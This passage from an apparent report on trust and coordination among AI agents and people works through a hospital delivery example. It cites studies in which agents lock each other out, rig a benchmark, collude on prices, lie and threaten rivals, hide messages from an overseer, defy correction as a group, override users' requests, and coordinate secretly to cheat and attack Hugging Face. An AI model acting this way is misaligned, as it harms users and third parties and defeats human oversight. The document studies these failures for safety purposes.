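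Centeio Jorge first tried to build this estimate from ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities named by Mayer and colleagues. In an experiment, participants helped two artificial agents collect products in a simulated supermarket, and could fetch an item, lie about it or give up. Their choices seemed to depend more on the effort and reward of each task than on their relationship with the agents. The later work therefore uses two quantities, competence (whether the person can do the task) and willingness (whether they will do it).

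An agent should store a teammate's ability and availability separately, because two teammates with the same overall score may need different responses. For example, a porter who doesn't know how to use the loading lift needs help, while one who can use it but finishes at three needs an earlier delivery.

### Counting right and wrong reports

A simple way to estimate reliability is to count how often a teammate has been right:

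reliability = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

If the warehouse's agent has given eight correct dates and two wrong ones, its reliability is 9/12, or 0.75. The score includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which stops a short record from producing an extreme result. An unknown teammate starts at 0.5, and one correct report raises its score to 0.67 rather than 1. The agent doing the scoring needs a separate count for each kind of task, and can include only reports that it later learned were right or wrong.

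The formula gives old and new results equal weight, so it adjusts slowly when a teammate changes. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes an alternative for agents that negotiate repeatedly. After each episode, the agent scores every other party between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted average of this score and the old one. If the old score has a weight of 0.8 and the new one 0.2, a single episode scored 0 lowers a score of 0.75 to 0.60. A third wrong date would lower the count-based score only to 0.69. But an episode that provides no evidence counts as 0.5, so it would lower a partner's score of 0.9 to 0.82.

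Language models don't necessarily follow either rule. In Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents could pay to check a partner's answers. They checked much less when the partner had a reliable record, but a single early failure largely prevented that reduction. The count-based formula, by contrast, gives early and late errors the same weight.

Smaller models may hardly use a teammate's track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models the answers of two AI peers, one that had always been right in the past and one that had always been wrong, then swapped their roles without warning. A model that trusted the record should have copied the formerly reliable peer's wrong answers, but one model's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% because it was judging the answers themselves.

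Judging an answer by its reasoning is sensible when the model can check that reasoning. A delivery date comes without any, so the agent has little to go on besides the teammate's record. Zhou and colleagues helped a model use such records better by splitting the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer, then sees the new question and the peers' answers. This raised the same model's accuracy from 56.7% to 67.6% without further training.

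### Two dates for one delivery

Suppose the buyer's agent considers Tuesday and Thursday equally likely before it receives any reports. A source with reliability r is right r/(1 − r) times as often as it is wrong, and this ratio is the weight of its report. A reliability of 0.75 gives a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and 0.9 gives 0.9/0.1 = 9.

When independent sources agree, their weights multiply. If the supplier's and the warehouse's agents each have a reliability of 0.75, each has a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and together they give Thursday a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. If the courier's agent has a reliability of 0.9, it gives Tuesday a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The two sides balance, so the reports give the buyer's agent no reason to favor either day.

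Two sources are independent here if an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If the two agents for Thursday are copies of one model and misread the same schedule in the same way, the second report adds no evidence. The weights are then 3 for Thursday and 9 for Tuesday, so Tuesday has a probability of 9/12, or 75%, whereas a majority vote would choose Thursday whether or not the two agents were independent.

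The balance also changes if the delivery could fall on any of five days. Two independent sources that are both wrong would rarely give the same wrong day, so their agreement is stronger evidence. If each source's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong days, Thursday becomes about four times as likely as Tuesday. Agreement between copies that make the same errors doesn't gain this extra weight.

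Most real sources are partly independent. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents running on the same model failed in similar ways when their projects were similar, even though they could talk to each other. Agents from different makers can also share an error if they read the same outdated file. The buyer's agent should ask each source where it got its date before it multiplies anything.

### When a check is worth its price

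With the odds even, the buyer's agent could pay someone to check. A check is worth buying only if its result could change the decision and the expected saving exceeds the fee. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models apply this rule. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about imperfect partners, such as whether to rely on them, check them or help them. The scenarios specified all the costs and probabilities, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice.

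GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3%. Most of the models bought too many tests. Testing nobody at the start was best in 32 scenarios, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. One such test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which could not have improved what followed.

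Some models also passed up information they could have gained by working with a partner. In one scenario, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837, against 1.860 for following one adviser), but it would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser would show whether that adviser was right, improving later decisions and cutting the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet chose the option with the lower initial cost in 14 of 15 scenarios of this kind. But in seven comparable cases where it could get the information through an explicit paid audit, it did so every time.

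More accurate reliability estimates wouldn't have solved this. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence in a subset of the scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. Judging how reliable a partner is seems to be a largely separate skill from deciding how to act on that judgment.

### One liar among four scouts

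Chu and Huang told the models how their partners might fail. The hospital's agent usually isn't told this, and neither were the agents in two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026.

In the first, an agent (the listener) made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

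The listener could find the liar because the scouts' areas partly overlapped. If two scouts report that a road is slow and a third reports that it is fast, the third becomes suspect. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules: one averages all the reports, and the other drops a scout once two others have contradicted it often enough to identify it as the liar. Newer models closed more of the gap between trusting every scout and knowing exactly who was lying. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% correct on the routes, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

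These scouts followed a script, so the lying scout never adapted. A cleverer liar would have lied only about things no other scout could see.

### Facts that only one member knows

Anthropic's second experiment tested whether agents listen to a lone colleague who is right. It used a "hidden profile", a type of problem from social psychology in which the facts that everybody shares point to the wrong choice. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is better. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses that the other judges don't. Each judge therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses for A, and three strengths and two weaknesses for B, so all three prefer B. They can discover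 their mistake only by sharing the facts that each of them alone knows.

In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two job candidates, investments or properties and then voted for one. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups on the other models. Tossing one coin for the whole group would have been right 50% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at exchanging information or acting on it, not at comparing the options.

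Human groups have the same weakness. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was divided among members (a "hidden profile") than when everyone had all of it. *Consilience* (2026) reports from the same analysis that groups also spent much more of the discussion on what they all knew than on what only some of them knew.

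Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave three such problems to people and to agents running on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model:

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

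Discussion closed about half the gap for people and less than a third for the agents. Larger groups of agents did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven.

The agents' main problem was that they didn't share what only they knew. When Li and colleagues had every agent state all its information in its first message, accuracy on a set of 18 problems rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. A lighter procedure raised accuracy to 80%. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. In the hospital's channel, the buyer's agent could ask everyone what they know about the delivery before anyone proposes a date.

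### Why more suspicion doesn't solve both problems

An agent that becomes more suspicious of a teammate who disagrees with the rest will do better with the scouts, where that teammate is the liar, but worse with a hidden profile, where that teammate may hold the missing fact. Anthropic concludes that no single level of suspicion can fix both problems.

The experiments by Li and colleagues support this. Instructing one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 88.9% to 30.6%. When all the GPT-4.1 agents had instructions to be confrontational, no group reached a majority for the right answer. (The Gemini result is shaky. It comes from only three problems, and on the set of 18 the same model got just 17.3% right without any dissenter.)

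An agent can check one difference between the two situations. The lying scout contradicts what others have observed themselves, while a colleague with a private fact contradicts only their conclusion. Suppose the courier's agent objects to Thursday because the hospital's loading bay will be closed that day. The supplier's and the warehouse's agents know nothing about the loading bay, so their outnumbering the courier's agent is no evidence against its claim. The buyer's agent should ask to see the closure notice rather than simply believe the claim, since a liar could invent a fact that nobody else can check.

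Human institutions make similar distinctions. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. AI agents have few such arrangements so far, and most have no reputation to lose when they meet in a channel.

### Judging whether a person can do a task

An agent that needs help from a person also has to choose whom to ask. It can easily rule out a porter who is on leave, but good will and integrity are harder to judge because, as Tielman and colleagues point out, a single action rarely reveals either. Some work happens out of sight, and the agent may not learn until much later whether a message was true.

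Nobody can directly measure how trustworthy a person is, so there is no correct answer to compare an agent's estimate with. In *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023) therefore propose judging the agent's decisions by their results. If an agent that estimates trust gets no better results than one that always trusts people, never trusts them or decides at random, its estimates are not improving its decisions.

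Agents can also ask people which tasks they are willing to do. In another of Centeio Jorge's experiments, participants carried out a simulated rescue with two virtual robots. One robot assigned tasks according to what the participant had said they were willing to do, and the other divided the effort equally. Participants wanted robots to consider their preferences only when the task wasn't critical, and cared more about efficiency in urgent work. The buyer's agent might therefore ask who would like to write the weekly summary, but choose someone competent and available to receive the scanners.

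When a person seems to have made a mistake, the agent should first consider what that person knows. If the buyer writes "book the crew for Tuesday" an hour after the delivery moved to Thursday, they probably missed the message. Tielman and colleagues connect such cases with research on "disobedient AI", where researchers argue that not following an instruction is sometimes in a person's own interest, for instance when they lack information. Tielman's team also wants agents to err on the side of trusting people too much, especially in morally sensitive situations. In the hospital, the agent can address both concerns in a few seconds with a message such as "The date has changed to Thursday, do you still want Tuesday?"

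The agent may doubt a claim without disputing the person's right to decide. If the buyer answers that Tuesday is fine because the crew has other work first, the agent should book Tuesday but not change its record of the delivery date to match.

### Deferring to people who are wrong

Language models often fail to keep these two things apart. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, has found that models adopt users' mistaken beliefs. Zhou and colleagues measured the same weakness with AI peers in place of users. One small model trained to solve mathematics problems alone got 64.9% of them right. When it was instead trained with two peers' answers in view, it got only 5.4% right if both peers were wrong, or 48.7% if the peers also showed their reasoning.

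The test was rather harsh, because one of the two peers had always been right during training, so the model had learned that somebody always has the correct answer and had never needed to reject both. But agents that work for people may have learned something similar. According to Anthropic, most applications test models on following instructions, where the only aim is to do what the user asks, so they get little practice in doubting a source. How far the figures apply to users is uncertain, because a person with authority over the agent might sway it more than a peer does, and the models in this test were far smaller than those companies now use.

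As a precaution, the agent can write down its own estimate before it reads the person's opinion, then report any difference. The buyer can then see whether the agent disagreed, though the agent may still be wrong.

### The fairness of scoring colleagues

An agent that judges people from descriptions may treat them unequally. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) ran 43,200 simulations with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with human participants. The models rated a manager and made decisions such as how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The study varied how competent, kind and honest the person seemed, as well as their age, gender and religion.

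The models responded to the relevant qualities more strongly than people did. Their ratings of a competent and an incompetent manager differed by 3.58 points on average, compared with 1.57 for the human participants. But most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Age and religion also affected some decisions about money, and these biases were stronger and more systematic than people's. Most models showed little bias of this kind in the manager scenario, which is the closest to office work.

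The counting formula can be unfair even though it ignores gender and religion and gives every newcomer the same score of 0.5. Suppose a new porter makes a mistake on their first delivery, which lowers their score to 0.33. An agent that always picks the person with the highest score will assign every later delivery to someone else, so the porter never gets a chance to raise it. To prevent this, the agent would have to give lower-scoring people some of the less critical tasks, which would also give it better information about them. The counts can also mislead if the most skilled person gets the hardest jobs and therefore fails more often.

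Centeio Jorge warns of further harms. An agent that infers willingness from behaviour may misread people with disabilities, people from other cultures or anyone who communicates in an unusual way. Someone may take a score out of context and use it to call a person untrustworthy in general. For example, a record that a porter was late for three deliveries is not evidence about their honesty and should not be used in a decision about promotion.

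A low score can also be self-fulfilling, because a person who believes that an agent distrusts them may cooperate less, which gives the agent more reason to avoid them. Centeio Jorge suggests that people should be able to signal when they feel misjudged, and that no one should be permanently excluded from certain tasks without their consent. The porter, for example, could see the entry about the failed delivery and add that the lift was out of order that morning.

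## Miscoordination, conflict and collusion among agents with different users

Agents that judge their teammates well can still get a bad result together, because each may work for a different user. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The type of failure depends on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

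Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose actions that don't fit together. The hospital's agent and the supplier's agent both want the scanners unloaded quickly on Thursday. If the hospital's agent has a forklift waiting at the front entrance and the supplier's agent sends the lorry to the back, nobody gains. Hammond and colleagues produced such a failure with two versions of GPT-3.5, an old model. They trained one on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training.

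Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It doesn't require hostility. An outcome counts as conflict if some other outcome would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. For example, a hospital's agent may withhold a deposit until the scanners it ordered arrive, while the supplier's agent withholds the scanners until the deposit arrives. Both sides would prefer to make the exchange, but neither will go first.

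Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason to oppose, and it is usually secret and harms a third party. For example, the supplier's agent and the contractor's agent could agree to approve every certificate without reading it, which would save both firms time but leave the hospital with the risk.

Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's.

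### One agent for everyone, or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people who share something each have their own agent acting for them. They used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, and 74 of the scenarios make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The users wanted different things and there was never enough for everyone, but sensible compromises were possible.

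The coordinator did better in all four settings:

| What the users share | Measure of success | Claude Opus 5: coordinator / team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Test machines needed before a software release | Value of the changes released, compared with the best possible plan | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
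| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the patients they displaced rebooked | 85% / 70% | 60% / 45% |
| A group food order or travel booking | One user's explicit request honoured | 88% / 44% | 75% / 37% |

These failures count as conflict under Hammond's definition because the users' goals differed. But most of them looked more like miscoordination, because the agents failed to act, to read a message in time or to agree on an order of priority.

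The clinic figures in the table come from scenarios in which information about a patient came in over separate calls. In one, a man on the blood thinner warfarin calls to reschedule a routine test. Later his daughter, calling another agent about her inhaler, mentions that he has started a new antibiotic. Together, these facts mean he needs a blood test that day. Teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 57% of urgent patients in such scenarios, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When each patient explained everything in one call, the team reached 93% and the coordinator 97%.

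Paliskara and colleagues also ran teams whose agents couldn't message each other. With the shared budget, these teams almost completely failed. Opus 5 reached 7% and Sonnet 5 reached 2%. In the clinic, however, teams using four of the five models did at least as well without messages as with them. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of patients when they couldn't send messages and about 70% when they could. The clinic's agents could all see the calendar and each patient's notes, so they had a shared record either way.

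### Agents that stall, override and invent

Many agents in the larger budget teams never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also wasted more of the budget on jobs that never finished, and this waste was the behaviour most closely associated with their lower scores.

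Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario. A developer who judged agents only by the group's total would therefore be rewarding them for interfering with other users' jobs.

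The food orders show the problem on a smaller scale. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. One of them, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking the team not to spend the budget on the expensive gluten-free dish, since two plain side dishes will do. An order that follows this note and feeds everyone costs $91.90. Across all the group orders and bookings, agents made at least one change that violated the key request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. With the two Claude models, more than 95% of such changes to another person's items came before that person's agent had sent any message. Agents later corrected some of these changes, but in fewer than half of the affected runs.

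The agent that placed the order often hadn't seen the request. In the runs that ended in an order, someone had sent that agent the request at least 94% of the time, but the message had reached the model before it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. The order honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs where the message arrived in time, and in 19% to 36% of runs where it didn't. Messages arrived late partly because the software delivered them only between an agent's turns.

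In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, agents also made at least one claim about people that nothing they had read supported. These counts are less certain than the others because another AI model identified the claims and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human judgement. The experiment doesn't show that invented claims caused the worse orders. Such claims would still do harm in the hospital's channel, where an invented "the ward has agreed to Thursday" might stop anyone from asking the ward.

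In the clinic, teams often failed to act on what one of their agents knew. When information was scattered, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the session for 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams missed. Opus 5 mostly booked these patients on a later day because it didn't move a routine appointment to make room.

### Remedies that worked in one setting and not another

With the shared budget, adding a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size. When the leader was instructed to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight users scored higher than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen didn't.

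In the hardest software release scenario, a leader without such guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38% of the best plan and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. Results rose to about 95% when the leader and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader dropped the last item at the start. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did equally well without a leader. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% that way, and to do better they needed an explicit instruction that the owner of the last item should stand down. Paliskara and colleagues ran each of these versions only about five times, but the improvement seems to come from an agreed order rather than from having a leader.

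For group orders, giving one agent the sole right to order made no difference. A technical check that blocked orders while the agent had unread messages worked better. When the researchers reran cases in which the team had originally failed, 73% of Opus 5 reruns with the check honoured the request, compared with 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Written house rules against changing other people's items also helped, but agents given those rules still overrode the key request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs.

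In the clinic, better instructions were enough to raise the separate agents' success rate above the coordinator's for both models. The instructions were to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success over all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. The coordinator never received these instructions, so the results don't show that separate agents are better than a single one when both have good guidance.

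The hospital could let one agent serve radiology, finance and purchasing. It could hardly share that agent with the supplier, because the agent would need to know both the hospital's spending limit and the lowest price the supplier would accept. It is more realistic for the two firms to agree on an order of priority and to check for unread messages before any payment.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

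Anthropic set up a sharper disagreement by giving three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each one for four hours.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs and tried to protect their own with increasingly aggressive software, which they sometimes disguised as another agent's. An episode could end when one agent locked the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three accepted a truce, but it could also not end at all.

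Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the 98% includes episodes in which one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action faster. In a hospital, an hour's lockout could do damage that a later truce wouldn't undo.

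Agents that made peace had usually recognised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their harmful programs, left apologies in shared files, explained the contradiction and asked a person to settle it. Anthropic suspects that making peace takes both the ability to foresee how others will react and the willingness to stop when instructions are ambiguous. It didn't vary the two separately, so this is a plausible reading of the transcripts.

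The same mistake could easily happen over a delivery date. If the hospital's agent enters Thursday and somebody keeps changing it to Friday, it might suspect an attack, when the supplier's agent may simply have instructions to keep Friday. Asking who changed the date, and why, takes much less effort than repeatedly changing it back. Tighter limits on each agent's access would prevent lockouts, but the two instructions would still contradict each other.

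In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions. The agents settled the matter peacefully, and perhaps even made a good technical decision, but nobody had asked the losing users whether they accepted the contest. An agent can propose such a test, but it should get its user's consent before agreeing to drop that user's version if it loses.

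### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic studied collusion with a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete by setting prices and buyers prefer the cheapest. Three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

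Without any direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. A common price that stays well above cost would be a better sign, but Anthropic doesn't report how large the margins were.

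Pricing software has apparently led to collusion in real markets. Hammond and colleagues describe research on German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing programs from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competing stations. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, and they could have colluded without being told to. They may have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable when the rival responds at once.

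Training also affects how agents treat others. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is encouraging, but developers face a difficult choice, because an agent that negotiates for a hospital still needs to resist exploitation.

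If the hospital asks the agents of four courier firms for quotes, it could require sealed offers so that the agents can't respond to each other's prices. Reading the agents' messages would help less, because the agents may be able to collude without messages or hide the ones they send. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time by concealing them in ordinary text.

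### Copies that make the same choice

Sealed offers would also fail if the four couriers' agents were copies of one model and all independently chose the same high price. Anthropic found many cases of agents independently making the same choice. For example, in a writing workshop with no set theme, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Agents that make the same choice can quickly exhaust a shared resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Retrying often would have been a good plan for a single agent, but every agent wrote a program that retried up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

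Agents that act alike do not always cooperate. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The agents all settled on the same strategy, which led them to betray each other at the same moment and lowered everyone's reward. Some decision theorists think similarity could help agents cooperate, because a player who faces a near-copy might reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so cooperate.

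The tendency of copies to miss the same errors matters most in a team that relies on agents to check each other. Say that the contractor's agent and a second agent each overlook 10% of forged certificates. If p is this rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both overlook a forgery is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the two agents' misses are uncorrelated, both miss 1% of forgeries. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If they always miss the same forgeries, the figure stays at 10%, and having more copies check them does not lower it. The hospital can estimate the overlap by planting faulty certificates and counting how often the second agent misses one that the first missed. The second agent would miss 10% of these if the agents were independent, and 55% if the correlation were 0.5.

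Anderson recommends that an agent's monitor always be a different model, ideally from a different family. The two should then share fewer blind spots, though they may still share some if they learned from similar text.

### Good members that make a worse group

An agent that behaves well alone may behave worse as part of a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups whose members had different roles and a common goal. Some groups acted as a consultancy on ten business problems, based on cases in which US agencies had punished companies. Others wrote software to recommend news or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In all twelve tasks, unethical choices could improve the business result.

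One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. A group of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the group averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The ethics score measured how well the agents followed Anthropic's published rules for Claude.

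The transcripts suggest two reasons. A manager agent split the work into parts, and agents with narrow tasks, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, considered only those tasks. Some agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then left them out of the conversation. Reviewers on the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, a reviewer approved a colleague's plan to promote misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

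Single agents refused more jobs than groups did, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores in the consultancy tasks. The rest remained when both sides had produced a proposal. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from groups also found the groups' proposals less ethical. The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in news recommendation. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested mostly showed no such gap. A developer has to test the group itself, because it may or may not behave as well as its members do alone.

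The hospital could run into this problem if it divides the search for "the cheapest safe installation" among several agents. An agent that only compares prices might never see the word "safe". Every subtask should therefore include the safety requirement, and agents should be able to report concerns directly to a person, since other agents can leave those concerns out of their messages.

A group can also lack a property that every member has. An agent is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it, change it or shut it down. Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. For example, the supplier's manager might stop an agent that is sending out orders, and another agent might notice the unfinished orders and send them. Each agent has obeyed its own user, but the work the manager tried to stop has continued.

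### Coordination that nobody authorised

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cybersecurity test when some that were supposed to work separately organised themselves. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a secret message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and set up a hierarchy. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had concluded that some tasks might be impossible, which apparently led them to cheat. Anderson writes that, in a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs.

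The causes are only partly clear. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to the group. Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much the group influenced its members. OpenAI had also switched off its usual monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the incident is limited evidence about how ordinary products behave.

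Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behavior. They state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. When Anderson wrote in August, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

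Anderson points out a tension between the remedies. Training agents to follow a group's plan should reduce miscoordination, but it makes large-scale collusion easier. Training them to stick to their own tasks protects against a bad group, but it may lead to more fights like the one over the programming language and make the agents harder to correct.

### Whose wishes come first

An agent in a mixed team needs a way to rank its own user's wishes, other people's wishes and the interests of the group. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that developers have implicitly designed most systems to satisfy one dominant user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes whose interests take precedence as partly a governance question that technical methods alone cannot settle.

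Developers' published rules settle some conflicts among the people an agent serves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user. Such rankings help when an operator and a user disagree, but they can't by themselves resolve a conflict between two users, such as the head of radiology and the finance office, who want incompatible things.

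The clearest solution for an agent that serves several people is to divide authority by subject. Radiology could decide which day the department can close, and finance how much the hospital may spend. If radiology can't close on the only day the hospital can afford, the agent should explain the clash to whoever has authority over both. It shouldn't favour the person who wrote last or most insistently. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, the instructions for ranking by value explicitly prohibited giving a user a larger share for promptness or cooperation alone.

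A personal agent starts from its own user's wishes, but it can also give some weight to other people's. Suppose a morning delivery is worth €100 more to the hospital than an afternoon one but costs the supplier an extra €600. If the hospital's agent counts each euro of the supplier's loss as λ euros, it will choose the morning only if

100 > 600λ,

which means a λ below one sixth. An agent that ignores the supplier has a λ of 0, and one that treats both firms equally has a λ of 1. The hospital should choose this number knowingly, because it is spending its own money on the supplier's convenience.

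A bargain often makes the number irrelevant. If the supplier offers a €200 discount for an afternoon delivery, the hospital is €100 better off than with a morning delivery, and the supplier is €400 better off. Even an agent completely loyal to the hospital should accept, if it has reason to believe the supplier will honour the discount.

Some wishes shouldn't be included in such a sum. *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants that serve several people at once, counts a session as successful only if it meets everyone's goals and constraints. A dinner that three colleagues enjoy but that makes the fourth ill would fail, however high the total enjoyment. This standard is too strict when there isn't enough for everyone, as with the overnight budget, but it is right for safety, privacy and decisions that belong to somebody else.

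A workable order of priorities for the hospital's agent would therefore start with those limits, which apply no matter who is asking. The agent would pursue its user's goals within them, accept small costs when the benefit to others is large, and ask its user before accepting a large cost. Other firms' agents will soon learn that large losses get attention, so the supplier's agent has a reason to report a €60 cost as €600. The hospital's agent can check such a claim by asking for the driver's invoice.

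## Establishing who a team member is

An invoice from the lorry driver is good evidence of what a delivery cost only if the driver really sent it. Before the hospital's agent relies on any message, it needs to establish which person, agent or organisation it is dealing with (identification) and check proof of the identity the sender claims (authentication).

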